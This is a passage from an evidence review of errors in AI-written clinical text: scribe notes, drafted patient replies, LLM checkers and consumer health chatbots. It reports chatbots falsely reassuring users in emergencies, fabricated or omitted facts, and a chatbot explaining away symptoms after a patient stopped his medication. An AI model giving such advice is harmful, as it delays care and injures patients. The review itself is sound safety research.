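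The strictness of the review also changes which errors appear most common. Missing facts made up 23% of the findings in the census, but 54 to 86% of the errors in three earlier audits with human reviewers. The strict AI reviewers upheld about 25% of the possible fabrications and 6% of the possible missing facts. A wrong dose is easy to prove, whereas people can reasonably disagree about whether a fact belonged in the note. The reviewers also rejected some claims of missing facts because the fact appeared elsewhere in the note, even though a doctor who read only the medication section would have missed it.

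The results are closer when researchers count the same thing. In *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI*, Taylor, Jost and colleagues (2026) had 31 physicians use an AI note-taker for two months and rate 356 of the 7,545 notes it drafted. The physicians reported an accidental omission in 18% of the rated notes. In the census, 15.4% of notes had a verified omission. In *Clinical AI Scribes in primary care*, Draper, Cox and colleagues (2025) tested seven products on eight simulated consultations and also found that omissions were the most common error.

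### Who could notice the error

The doctor who signs a note was at the consultation, so she can check the text against her own memory, including whether she examined the patient. A colleague who opens the note a month later was not there and has no reason to doubt an examination that another doctor signed for. The best chance of catching the error is therefore when she signs, while she still remembers the patient, but she may be signing the last of 20 notes at the end of the day.

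The census counted errors in drafts and did not measure how many a signing doctor would catch. Fox and colleagues cite an indirect comparison by Bergman and colleagues (2026), all of whom work for the company whose product they tested. Clinicians working without help found an error in 6.2% of the AI-written notes, while an automated reviewer found one in 24.4% of the same notes. If the automated reviewer was right every time, the clinicians missed about three quarters of the faulty notes. But the reviewer may have raised false alarms, and clinicians don't agree on what counts as an error. In a separate study by Bergman, ten clinicians judged whether flagged errors were genuine, and their agreement was only 0.24 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is complete agreement.

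### Draft replies to patients

When a patient messages a clinic, AI software can draft a reply for a clinician to send, edit or discard. The clinician can see the patient's question and judge whether the draft answers it, but may not notice what the draft leaves out, such as an instruction to go to hospital if pain gets worse or a warning that depends on something in the patient's record.

Errors in drafts are common. In *Retrieval-Augmented Guardrails for AI-Drafted Patient-Portal Messages* (Chen, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025), a physician reviewed 100 drafts from Stanford's patient portal and found at least one error in 57. The rate for ordinary drafts is probably lower, because the team chose roughly equal numbers of drafts that an AI checker had flagged and drafts it had passed, while the checker flagged only about a fifth of drafts overall. The errors ranged from faulty clinical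 reasoning to unclear wording, and many would not hurt anyone.

A different Chen (2024) led a study of GPT-4's draft replies to 100 hypothetical messages from cancer patients. About 7% of the drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death, according to *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI for drafting responses* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025).

Biro and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence on whether physicians catch such errors. They planted errors in AI-drafted messages and asked physicians to review them. Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, a companion paper to the census, that the physicians caught between a quarter and a third of the errors. They caught missing facts about as often as wrong statements, which goes against the idea that missing facts are always much harder for a reader to find. Perhaps a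 message is short enough that a physician can think through what it should contain, which she can't do with a summary of 180 pages. But the physicians may just not have been checking for either kind of error very carefully.

Clinicians ignore most drafts, so missing two thirds or more of planted errors is less alarming than it looks. In the live trials that Hu and colleagues reviewed, clinicians used between 12% and 36% of drafts. Afshar and colleagues (2024) found that clinicians sent 2.6% of drafts with little or no editing, and *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* describes the need for editing as nearly universal.

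Editing a draft protects the patient only if the physician corrects the dangerous part. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026) reports that errors and extraneous details in drafts leave physicians with more editing to do. A physician can delete several unnecessary paragraphs and still send a reply that lacks an essential warning. However, Hu and colleagues note that some physicians in a trial by Tai-Seale and colleagues (2024) kept the pleasantries and rewrote the substance.

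Patients would be safer if clinicians chose the better drafts, and some evidence suggests that they do. When Yan and colleagues (2024) improved the instructions used to generate drafts, physicians accepted significantly more of them, with or without edits. But when Afshar's team revised its instructions, clinicians gave fewer negative ratings but used no more drafts. Use later rose from 17.5% to 35.8%, after nurses had joined the group. In another trial, clinicians cited tone and relevance, as well as accuracy, as obstacles to using the drafts. Rejecting drafts for how they sound would do little to catch a missing warning in one that reads well.

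As a rough calculation from these figures, suppose 70 of 1,000 drafts could cause severe harm and clinicians use 200 of the 1,000. If they were as likely to choose a dangerous draft as a safe one, they would use 14 dangerous drafts. If they then caught a quarter to a third of the errors, nine to 11 dangerous replies would reach patients. That number would fall to about five if they were half as likely to choose a dangerous draft as a safe one. The inputs come from separate studies, and physicians may catch a life-threatening error more often than an ordinary planted one, so the true number could be much lower.

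### Whether a second AI can check

A hospital could use another LLM to compare each note with the transcript before the doctor sees it. In their companion paper, Fox and colleagues tested how well such checkers, known as judges, find missing facts. They first checked notes against a list of facts from the consultation and corrected them. They then made flawed copies by removing one fact, or by adding or altering something, and recorded how often each judge scored the flawed copy below the intact one. Random scoring would put the flawed copy lower half the time.

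Eight versions of a general judge scored between 0.79 and 0.94 when the error was an addition or alteration, and between 0.50 and 0.63 when it was a missing fact. The versions differed in whether the researchers asked about completeness as well as accuracy, asked for a verdict or a score, and asked once or eight times, but none of these changes made much difference. The judge can compare an added statement with the transcript, but when asked whether anything is missing, it has no particular sentence to check.

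The researchers got better results when they had the software first list the facts in the transcript and then check whether each one appeared in the note. This replaces one open question with many specific ones, such as whether the note includes the patient's clindamycin allergy. A doctor who opens the allergy list before prescribing makes a similar check. In practice, a checker has no intact copy of the note for comparison, so the more useful test is how often it flags a note when shown only one version.

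| Method | Notes with a missing fact that it flagged | Complete notes that it flagged |
|---|---|---|
| General judge that scored the note (best version) | 8.3% | 6.5% |
| General judge that gave a yes/no verdict on accuracy and completeness | 40 to 42% | 32% |
| Separate steps to list the facts and check each one | 24.6% | 2.7% |
| One prompt to list the facts and check each one | 36.9% | 6.2% |

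The single prompt did better on the missing facts that the researchers graded critical, finding 59% of them. Even so, a doctor could easily trust an unflagged note too much. Suppose 18% of notes lack an important fact, as in the study by Taylor and colleagues. Of 1,000 notes, the prompt would flag 66 of the 180 incomplete ones and 51 of the 820 complete ones. Of the 883 unflagged notes, 114 (13%) would still lack an important fact. If doctors signed unflagged notes without reading them, the harm could easily outweigh the checker's benefit.

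Some of the general judges' poor results came from the researchers' decision to keep costs realistic by having them answer without reasoning first. The single prompt became useful only when the model could reason first. A judge based on Google's Gemini, which could not run without reasoning, flagged about 20% of the incomplete notes and at most 4% of the complete ones with an ordinary prompt. The difference between added and missing content remained, but newer or better-resourced judges will probably find more missing facts than the 0.50 to 0.63 range suggests.

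The finding that listing facts works best may also be circular, because the researchers built their test by listing facts. They reply that a simpler fact-listing method with different prompts did about as well when comparing flawed and intact copies. The listing method and the best general judge disagreed on 35 notes, and a physician reviewed ten of these without knowing which method had given which verdict. He agreed with the listing method on all ten, but he was one of the paper's authors. The cut-offs set on the test notes did not work on real products' notes from the census, so a hospital would have to set its own.

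Deciding which facts matter is a separate problem. Ahmad and colleagues had an LLM score 91 summaries for completeness and found that it gave low scores mainly because the summaries didn't repeat the patient's name after the first sentence. CARE, a method by Bedi and colleagues (2026), has LLMs judge how important each sentence in the record is and whether the summary covers it, which becomes expensive for a long record.

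OmitEHR ranks sentences by importance using what clinicians wrote in the past, so it needs an LLM only to check the top 100. Lin and colleagues report that it costs 3 to 13 cents and takes less than 20 seconds per summary. It found 5.6 confirmed missing facts per summary, compared with 3.3 for a version that used an LLM to judge importance. Neither clinician confirmed the other 4.4 of OmitEHR's ten candidates, so a busy doctor would have to dismiss almost as many suggestions as she accepted. Because the program learned from clinicians' habits, it will also tend to give a low rank to facts that clinicians habitually leave out, even important ones.

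Clinicians' past replies also help an AI checker find errors in draft messages. Chen and colleagues compared a checker that saw only the patient's message, the draft and details from the record with one that also saw up to five earlier clinician replies to similar messages. A physician had marked 102 specific errors. The first checker found 30 of them and raised 102 false alarms, while the second found 59 and raised 75. The earlier replies give the checker an idea of what the new one should contain. Even with them, it missed 43 errors, and more than half of its warnings were wrong by the physician's standard.

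### Errors in notes that people write

Doctors also leave things out. To build their test, Fox and colleagues used AI to compare 98 notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the same consultations. Every note had at least one material discrepancy. The notes from British primary care averaged 10.7 and the American ones 7.1. In the British set, 56% of all the discrepancies were missing facts. Many of these omissions may be good practice, since a concise note leaves out details on purpose. The lenient reviewer in the census also found an error in nearly every AI-written note, so these figures can't show which kind of note is safer.

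A fair comparison of AI and human notes needs the same consultations and the same reviewers. Palm and colleagues (2025), who had ties to the company whose product they evaluated, reported hallucinations in 31% of AI notes and 20% of physicians' notes for the same consultations. In a larger comparison, Reddy and colleagues (2026) collected notes on five standardised cases from 11 AI products and 18 people. Thirty raters, who did not know which notes were which, scored the AI notes lower on every aspect of quality. These results favour human notes, but the size of any difference in patient safety is unknown. The raters used a version of an existing quality scale. In an earlier study of emergency department notes, two raters' scores for the same note on that scale were almost unrelated.

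The doctor's involvement in writing a note may matter as much as the number of errors in it. When she writes the note herself, she goes back over the consultation and decides what to leave out. If software drafts it, the draft may omit something she never considered, and she has to notice the omission while reading a page that looks finished.

Without a summary, a doctor often has ten minutes to read 180 pages, so she skims the recent notes and may never reach the cardiologist's letter. By the fifth test for the reported cases, the summary caused the bleed only if she would have found the apixaban without it. If hurried doctors working from the record found a drug like this for 70 patients in 100, and summaries included it for 90, doctors who relied on the summaries would miss it for ten patients instead of 30. But for some of those ten, a doctor skimming the record might have seen the drug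 in yesterday's ward notes, and the summary would have put those patients in danger.

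## Patients and other lay readers

A man who asks a chatbot about chest pain has fewer protections against a wrong answer than a doctor who reads a faulty summary. The doctor can still examine her patient, and a pharmacist may still question her order. The chatbot's only information about the man is what he types, and he may not know which symptoms matter, so he can cause a wrong answer by leaving something out. He then has to judge the answer without medical training, and no colleague reviews his decision if he chooses to stay in bed.

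The earlier calculation assumed that somebody stops half of all wrong decisions. If nobody stopped any, the 87.5 injuries would double to 175. For patients, the share stopped is probably between zero and half, because relatives sometimes object and patients may still go to hospital when their symptoms worsen, though perhaps too late.

Patients know some things that a doctor reading a summary does not. They can feel their pain, remember when it started and know which tablets they take, but this helps only if they mention it.

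### What people achieved with a chatbot

The best evidence on lay readers comes from a randomised experiment by Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026), reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*. In late 2024 they asked 1,298 adults in Britain to imagine having the symptoms described in a written scenario. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, ranging from a common cold to bleeding around the brain, and agreed on the right next step for each. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain the symptoms. Participants chose one of five next steps, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance, and named the conditions they had considered.

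Three groups used an LLM (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+). The control group used whatever they would normally use at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted site such as the National Health Service's. Each group gave 600 answers.

When the researchers gave the LLMs the full scenarios, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and the right next step in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right next step in fewer than 44.2%. Across all four groups, 43% of the chosen next steps were right, compared with 20% for random guessing. The control group did about as well as the LLM users on the next step, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high, which implies that it named one in a little under half of cases.

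This study's control group shows how lay readers did without a chatbot, whereas the Qazi trial could not show how its doctors would have done without advice. On average, the chatbots neither improved nor worsened people's choice of where to seek care, though they may have helped some participants and misled a similar number of others. All four groups, including the control group, tended to underestimate how urgent the scenarios were, so people can wrongly reassure themselves without a chatbot.

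Much of the models' knowledge was missing from the final answers. In conversations with participants, the models mentioned a relevant condition only 66% to 73% of the time. Bean and colleagues read 30 of the conversations closely and found that 16 began with a message that left out necessary information. In seven of those, the participant mentioned more symptoms later.

Participants then failed to use about half of the relevant suggestions they received. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these were relevant. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were relevant, so participants did little better than picking from the suggestions at random. One participant explained a choice by saying the AI had seemed pretty confident.

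One scenario describes a 20-year-old student who suddenly develops a very severe headache at the cinema. The cause is a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain that needs emergency treatment. Two participants sent GPT-4o similar messages that mentioned a terrible headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. GPT-4o advised one to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Only the second participant had written that the headache came on suddenly.

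Sudden onset is a classic sign of this kind of bleed, and a doctor would have asked about it. But the participant's omission doesn't fully excuse the first answer, because a severe headache with a stiff neck and sensitivity to light can also mean meningitis, another emergency. LLMs can also give different answers to the same message, so the missing detail may not be the only reason for the opposite advice.

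The participants were paid £2.25 to act out an illness. Someone with a real headache of this kind would probably remember how it started, although pain and fear might make their description worse in other ways. The models are also old by now. Bean and colleagues expect newer ones to score higher on medical tests, but say it's unclear whether users will benefit. When an LLM played the patient instead, it chose the right next step 57% of the time. A developer who tested a chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore overestimate how well real people would do with it.

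### Emergencies that ChatGPT Health rated too low

Unlike Bean's study, which tested people and models together, a test at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, looked only at the chatbot's advice. OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a version of its chatbot for health questions, on 7 January 2026, and the Mount Sinai team tested it between 9 and 11 January. *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* (Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The team wrote 60 cases, and three physicians decided whether the patient in each should stay at home, see a doctor within weeks, see a doctor within 24 to 48 hours, or go to the emergency department immediately. The team made 16 versions of each case by varying the patient's race and sex, any obstacles to getting care, and whether the message included a misleading opinion, such as a friend's view that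 it was nothing serious.

When researchers tested ChatGPT Health on two emergencies, an asthma attack and diabetic ketoacidosis (in which a lack of insulin makes the blood acidic), it recommended waiting 24 to 48 hours in 33 of 64 answers, or 52%. Each illness was described with and without test results, and asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. News reports widely repeated the 52% figure, but the researchers also tested four textbook emergencies, including stroke and a severe allergic reaction, and none of those 128 answers understated the urgency. Across all six illnesses, the error rate was 17%. Neither percentage shows how often ChatGPT Health misses emergencies in general, because both depend on which illnesses the researchers chose.

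The asthma answers still show how such text could mislead a patient. One explanation described the patient's slightly raised carbon dioxide as an early sign that he was not breathing well enough. The answers then played this down, for example by noting that he could still speak in full sentences, and most recommended a doctor's visit within two days. A frightened patient may be relieved by this advice and not notice, as a doctor could, that it conflicts with the warning.

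Other people's opinions also affected the advice. In borderline cases, adding a misleading opinion raised the share of changed answers from 3.3% to 13.3%, though nearly all stayed within the range the physicians considered acceptable. A clinician's own ideas similarly influenced the models in the study by Lopez and colleagues.

The suicide safeguards were inconsistent too. A banner with a crisis line number appeared for only four of 14 descriptions of suicidal thoughts. For one patient it appeared in all 16 answers, but when the researchers added normal test results to the same message, it appeared in none.

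OpenAI has said that ChatGPT Health "isn't intended for diagnosis or treatment", as Healthcare Brew (2026) reported. Ramaswamy and colleagues argue that people use such tools to decide how urgently they need care, regardless of the disclaimers.

The test's instructions required the chatbot to choose one of the four levels even if it would normally have asked for more information. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, object that consumers don't use health chatbots this way. Ramaswamy's team expects real use to be harder, because patients leave out symptoms and misapply advice. Bean's results partly support both sides, since several participants added important details later in the conversation, but most of those who began with too little information did not.

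Fraile Navarro and colleagues gave the Mount Sinai cases to six other models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google to measure how much the test's format affects the result. They presented the cases either in the original wording or as a patient might describe them, with the same facts. They had the models answer either with a letter for one of the four levels or in ordinary prose. The table shows how many answers about the asthma and ketoacidosis emergencies were scored as too low.

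| Wording of the case | Answer as a letter | Answer in prose |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 17% | 35% |
| Patient's own style | 21% | 50% |

The error rate was therefore highest in the format closest to ordinary use, which seems to weaken the team's own criticism of the test. But the prose answers scored as not urgent enough generally told the patient to see a doctor the same day. The scale had no same-day level, so the LLM reviewers counted this advice as 24 to 48 hours. For ketoacidosis without test results, the models typically told the patient to check his glucose and ketones immediately, and to go to the emergency department if they were high or he couldn't check them. A doctor rated 20 of 23 sampled answers as safe, and did not agree that the asthma patient had to go to the emergency department.

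The format had the opposite effect in another experiment in the same paper, which used an asthma case the team had prepared. Gemini 3.1 Pro recommended emergency care in none of 25 answers when it had to give a letter, and in all 25 when it answered in prose. The percentages therefore depend heavily on how researchers ask the question and score the answer. Fraile Navarro and colleagues did not test ChatGPT Health, and they used only the basic version of each case. ChatGPT Health had rated one of the four emergencies too low on those versions, so 25% is a fairer comparison with their 17% than 52% is.

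About 60% of the prose answers made urgent care depend on something the patient had to check or watch for. This advice is sensible if the patient follows it, but Bean's participants often failed to use correct suggestions, and a patient who remembers only "see a doctor today" may not check his ketones. The models asked the patient a question in 37% of the prose answers. The test ended after one answer, so it can't show whether he would have replied or whether his reply would have improved the advice.

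Tests of other models suggest that the risk differs considerably between products. *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models* compared three newer models on questions about breathing and lung problems. Each model gave 50 answers to high-risk questions. ChatGPT-5.5 rated the risk too low in four answers, Gemini 3.5 Flash in eight and Grok 4.1 in eleven.

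In *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, a small British comparison, ChatGPT and Gemini recommended going to hospital in all five emergencies. The health service's online symptom checker did so in four. For the fifth, a dangerous rise in eye pressure, it recommended a call with a nurse.

An older study, *Comparison of Diagnostic and Triage Accuracy*, found that ChatGPT 3.5 gave unsafe advice in 41% of 37 real emergency department cases and ChatGPT 4.0 in 22%. Newer models probably do better than either, but these studies used different cases, so their error rates do not form a trend.

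### The case for using chatbots

A chatbot answers at any hour, costs little or nothing, and does not require an appointment. Girish Nadkarni, the senior author of the Mount Sinai study, told Healthcare Brew that "the need for these tools is real" because access to healthcare is limited. His team does not tell people to stop using chatbots, but Mount Sinai's *Research Identifies Blind Spots in AI Medical Triage* (2026) advises people with symptoms such as chest pain, shortness of breath or confusion to seek medical care directly and not to rely solely on a chatbot.

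How much a patient gains from a chatbot depends on what he would otherwise do. Bean's control group could look up symptoms on a good public website, so the chatbots were compared with a strong alternative. Someone who would otherwise do nothing for three weeks while waiting for an appointment might benefit more, because even unreliable advice could get him to hospital in time. But if a visit would cost him a day's pay, he also has a stronger reason to accept advice that he can wait. In the Mount Sinai test, mentioning problems with insurance, transport or work made no clear difference to how urgent the advice was, though the study was too small to rule out an important effect.

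Some direct evidence suggests that software can improve people's decisions. *Artificial intelligence (AI)-supported symptom self-assessment led to more appropriate patient care-seeking decisions* (Xi, 2026) summarises a study by Cotte and colleagues of patients who used an AI platform to assess their symptoms. The patients became less uncertain about what to do and used healthcare more appropriately. The result may not apply to general chatbots, because many symptom checkers ask a series of questions, so users don't have to know what to mention. Reduced uncertainty also helps only when the advice is right, since a patient who feels certain that he can safely ignore a heart attack is worse off than one who is unsure.

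Chatbots can also question patients. In a clinic study in Boston, 98 patients talked to a Google chatbot up to five days before seeing their doctor. According to Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs*, in more than half of cases the chatbot's suggestions matched the diagnosis that doctors eventually confirmed. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real patients* (2026) reports that doctors watched every conversation and never had to stop one for the safety reasons set in advance, but corrected or added to up to six of them.

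The study is a valuable addition to the written cases because its patients were real, but it had no comparison group, and Google's parent company paid for it. There were no safety stops among the 98 patients, but the true rate could still be about 3%, or 30,000 people per million users. More importantly, every patient had a doctor watching and an appointment within days. The study therefore supports using a chatbot to prepare for a visit much more than using one to decide whether to go.

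Success stories are common too. Bean and colleagues cite a 2023 newspaper report that ChatGPT explained a child's chronic pain after 17 doctors had failed to. Such reports show that a chatbot can help, but not how often, because people are more likely to publicise a remarkable diagnosis than an ordinary wrong answer.

Cautious advice also has drawbacks. ChatGPT Health recommended more care than necessary in 65% of answers for patients who could safely have stayed at home. It never sent them to the emergency department, and mostly suggested a routine visit to a doctor. If enough people followed such advice, they would lengthen the waits to see a doctor that make chatbots attractive.

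### Three routes to injury

A lay reader can be harmed by false reassurance, self-treatment or stopping a prescribed treatment. These differ in what the reader has to do and in who might prevent the injury. The triage tests measure only false reassurance.

False reassurance harms people who are already ill by delaying their care. The pastor who sued OpenAI over his lung clots alleges this kind of injury. The harm from a delay depends on the illness. A few hours can decide whether someone survives a brain bleed but hardly matter for a cold. A patient who gets worse may still correct the mistake, unless he asks the chatbot again and gets the same reassurance.

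Harmful self-treatment can injure someone who had nothing seriously wrong with him, as sodium bromide did to the man who used it in place of table salt. Advice that is reasonable for most people can also be dangerous for a particular reader. Suppose a man asks what to take for back pain and the chatbot suggests ibuprofen. He has kidney disease, which ibuprofen can make worse, but he doesn't mention it because he is asking about his back. A pharmacist might ask about other illnesses before selling him the tablets, but nobody will if he takes them from a supermarket shelf. More dangerous drugs require a prescription, which gives a doctor a chance to intervene unless the patient buys them online or already has some at home.

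Stopping a prescribed treatment is the easiest of the three because patients don't have to buy anything or go anywhere, but they may not notice the protection they lose. For example, a man who stops taking a blood thinner may be pleased that his bruises are fading, but his higher risk of a stroke causes no symptoms until he has one. If he tells a chatbot about the improvement, it may treat it as evidence that he was right to stop. His doctor may not find out until the next appointment, and a pharmacist could notice only when he doesn't collect more tablets.

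When stopping a drug does cause symptoms, a chatbot may explain them away, as reporters found in the messages of the software engineer with epilepsy. Testing whether chatbots send people with new symptoms to the right place would not necessarily reveal this danger, because a chatbot could send everyone having a stroke or asthma attack to hospital and still help a patient stop taking the drug that was preventing one.

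## Whether the human check stops more harm than it lets through

The calculation of injuries from AI text leaves out the patients whom correct advice protects from a doctor's mistake, and they may outnumber the patients whom wrong advice hurts. To judge whether an advisory system does more good than harm, a hospital needs the number of patients in both groups, for the same readers and cases.

### Gains and losses

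Advice matters most when the reader and the AI disagree and one of them is right. For these cases, the two reliance measures give a simple account:

**right decisions gained = share of cases with the reader wrong and the AI right × RAIR**

**right decisions lost = share of cases with the reader right and the AI wrong × (1 − RSR)**

When Chanda and colleagues tested CORA, the dermatology system that cites its sources, they recorded physicians' answers before and after they saw CORA's. In 171 of the 736 decisions (23.2%), the physician was wrong at first and CORA was right, and the physician switched in 110 of these. In another 48 (6.5%), the physician was right at first and CORA was wrong, and the physician gave up the right answer in 17. Physicians therefore switched from wrong to right in 14.9% of all decisions and from right to wrong in 2.3%.

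That makes a net gain of 12.6 percentage points. Accuracy rose by slightly less, 11.8 points, because physicians also abandoned six right answers that CORA agreed with. Even if all 23 abandoned answers count as losses, each would have to do almost five times as much harm as a corrected answer prevents to cancel out the benefit. Exam questions don't measure how much harm an answer would do, but there is no obvious reason to expect such a high ratio.

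The result can reverse for a more expert reader. Suppose a specialist is right and the AI wrong in 6% of her cases, and she is wrong and the AI right in 3%. If she relies on it as CORA's physicians did, the advice changes 2.1% of her decisions from right to wrong (6% × 35.4%) and 1.9% from wrong to right (3% × 64.3%), making her slightly less accurate overall. At these rates of reliance, advice stops helping once the reader is right in about 1.8 times as many disagreements as the AI.

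The specialist can't solve this just by being harder to persuade. The dermatologists in the study by Küper and colleagues gave up only 14.4% of their right answers when the AI was wrong, but they also accepted only 10% of its corrections. If she responded to the AI as they did, 0.9% of her decisions would change from right to wrong and 0.3% from wrong to right, a worse result than before.

These comparisons are with a physician working alone. If the physician is meant to be a check on the AI, it also makes sense to compare with what would have happened if nobody had checked, and the counts from the CORA study make that possible.

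| CORA's answer | Decisions | Physician right at the end | Physician wrong at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 644 | 577 | 67 |
| Wrong | 92 | 31 | 61 |

The physicians ended up right in 31 of the cases where CORA was wrong, and wrong in 67 of the cases where it was right. CORA made the physicians more accurate, but they would have been right 87.5% of the time instead of 82.6% if they had accepted all of its answers.

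A hospital shouldn't remove the physician because of this result. The exam questions included the relevant facts, whereas in a clinic somebody has to find them. The count also weights all errors equally, so stopping an answer that would have killed someone counts no more than stopping any other wrong answer.

### Errors that the reader and the AI share

The injury calculation treated the AI's errors and the reader's as independent, but some cases are hard for both. In this invented example, half the cases are easy and half are hard.

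| Cases | AI wrong | Errors the reader misses | Advice both wrong and accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy half | 1% | 10% | 0.1% |
| Hard half | 9% | 60% | 5.4% |
| All cases | 5% | 35% (simple average) | 2.75% |

Readers accept wrong advice in 2.75% of cases, whereas multiplying the AI's average error rate (5%) by the average rate at which readers miss errors (35%) gives only 1.75%. The figures differ because nine in ten of the AI's errors fall in the hard half of cases, where readers miss 60% of them. Overall, readers miss 55% of the AI's actual errors. The earlier calculation for a million pieces of advice used the same averages, so with this pattern of easy and hard cases, its estimate would rise from 87.5 injuries to 137.5.

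An experiment's result depends on how it gets its errors. Researchers who plant errors evenly across easy and hard cases would measure 35% here, while those who wait for the AI to make its own mistakes would measure 55%.

CORA was wrong more often when the physician's first answer was also wrong (44 of 215 decisions, or 20%) than when it was right (48 of 521, or 9%). If the two had erred independently, both would have been wrong about 27 times, not 44. None of those 44 decisions ended in a right answer. A few of them may reflect mistakes in the exam's answer key, which would make a correct physician and a correct AI both look wrong.

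Dependence can also help. An AI is much safer if its errors fall mostly in cases that people judge well than if it is equally accurate but errs mostly in cases they judge badly. If the AI in the example were wrong in 9% of the easy cases and 1% of the hard ones, readers would accept wrong advice in only 0.75% of cases. Some LLM errors are easy for readers to catch. *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) found that, in Kenyan clinics, a model had expanded "FGC" as "female genital circumcision" when the clinician meant "fair general condition". The clinician who typed the abbreviation would be unlikely to believe this.

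### When the model alone does better

A late-2023 trial by Goh and colleagues was an early sign that access to a capable model does not automatically lead to good decisions. Access to GPT-4 barely raised doctors' scores, even though GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than doctors who didn't have it (95% confidence interval 2 to 30).

The doctors may have seen correct answers and rejected them, or the questions they had to write themselves may not have drawn out the model's best answers. The scores alone don't show which happened. Inexperience probably contributed, since 32% of the participants had never used generative AI.

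Some of the same researchers then built a system that did not depend on the doctor's skill at writing prompts. In *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), Everett, Bunning and colleagues gave GPT-4 a long set of instructions for working with a clinician. The clinician and the model each analysed the case, and the system then produced a table of where they agreed and disagreed, with a short critique of every diagnosis. Seventy American physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The cases and scoring were the same as in the Goh trial.

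The researchers also varied when physicians saw the model's analysis. One group of 27 saw it before giving their own analysis. The other group of 43 first answered using ordinary references, then saw the model's analysis and could revise their answers.

| Condition | Average score |
|---|---|
| Physicians with ordinary references | 75% |
| Physician first, then AI | 82% |
| AI first, then physician | 85% |
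| AI alone | 87% to 90%, depending on the figure used |

Physicians scored higher with the AI than with ordinary references, whether they saw the AI first or second. The three-point gap between the two orders could be chance, but physicians who saw the AI first scored 8.9 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.1 to 16) on the final diagnosis and next steps, which matter most to a patient.

After seeing the AI's analysis, physicians in the group that answered first improved their score for the diagnosis and next steps in 52 cases and lowered it in 12. The gains were also bigger, totaling 102 points on this 0-to-4 part of the score, against 13 points lost. Everett and colleagues also found fewer very low scores with AI, which is encouraging because a terrible decision is more likely to injure a patient than a slightly imperfect one.

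The same count can't be made for the physicians who saw the AI first, because they gave no earlier answer to compare. Their higher score shows that relying on this model helped on these six cases, where it was usually right. With a weaker model, or on cases this one often got wrong, relying on it could cause more errors than it prevented.

Asking the AI second had a different drawback, because seeing the physician's diagnoses made the model more likely to repeat them. In a sample of cases, its analysis included all three diagnoses 48% of the time when it had seen them and 3% of the time when it had not. This happened even though the model was told to disregard the physician's answer, and the models tested by Lopez and colleagues behaved similarly.

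Physicians in Everett's study gained more than those in Goh's, and the researchers credit the design of the system. That is plausible, but only 8% of them were first-time users of generative AI, so experience may explain some of the difference.

Specialists have also scored below their software on harder cases. In *An auditable conditional-strategy framework for open-ended decision-making in complex lung cancer* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2026), 250 Chinese physicians wrote treatment plans for complicated cases. The researchers scored each plan out of 100 for how fully it covered the requirements set by a panel of senior specialists.

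Physicians' plans averaged 53 points without help, 61 with a search tool and 66 with the AI system. The system's own plans were shorter but scored 19 points higher than those of physicians who used it. Some of the researchers work for a medical technology company, and physicians lost points for requirements they knew but didn't mention. Even so, the result fits the pattern in the diagnostic trials.

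That pattern extends beyond medicine. *Artificial stupidity or logimorphism*, an article about the language people use for AI, summarises a review by Vaccaro and colleagues of 106 experiments in many fields. People with AI outperformed people alone in 85% of the studies, by an average of 0.64 standard deviations. But the combination did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, and the shortfall was largest in decision-making tasks.

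A reader using an AI does better than she would alone if she gains more right answers from it than she loses. She does better than the AI alone if she corrects more of its errors than she adds. CORA's physicians met only the first condition, so they did better with the AI than without it, but no better than the AI alone.

Two medical meta-analyses from 2026, cited by Bokov and colleagues, found that clinicians using LLMs did better than clinicians alone on several measures of diagnosis. The size of the benefit varied with the model, the study design and the type of case. Both reported a substantial risk of bias, including journals' tendency to publish favourable results, so the true average benefit is probably smaller than reported.

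### Patients in Kenyan clinics

Penda Health, a private network of clinics in and around Nairobi, provides better evidence than written cases, which cannot show what happens to patients. Its patients mostly see clinical officers, who train for three years and then complete a supervised internship. These officers diagnose and prescribe by themselves, often with no senior colleague to consult. They make more mistakes than specialists would, so good advice should help them a great deal if the account of gains and losses is right.

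Penda built GPT-4o into its patient records under the name AI Consult. In the version most of the research covers, the model reads the clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green tick if it finds no problem, a yellow bell for a moderate concern, or a red pop-up for a serious one. The clinician must acknowledge a red alert but can ignore what it recommends.

In early 2025 Penda gave AI Consult to a randomly chosen half of its clinicians at 15 clinics. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025) compared the two groups over 39,849 visits. Physicians who did not know which clinicians had the tool rated the notes from 5,666 of these visits. In the main study period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (about one fewer for every 18 visits) and 13% fewer treatment errors (about one fewer for every 14 visits).

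OpenAI, which makes the model, funded the study, helped analyse it and selected the raters. The raters agreed with each other only modestly better than chance about whether a visit contained an error. They also judged care from the notes, and AI Consult prompts clinicians to write fuller notes, so some of the improvement may reflect fuller notes more than better care.

In telephone calls eight days after the visit, 3.8% of patients whose clinician had the tool said they were not feeling better, compared with 4.3% of the other patients. This difference could be due to chance, and about 60% of patients did not give an answer.

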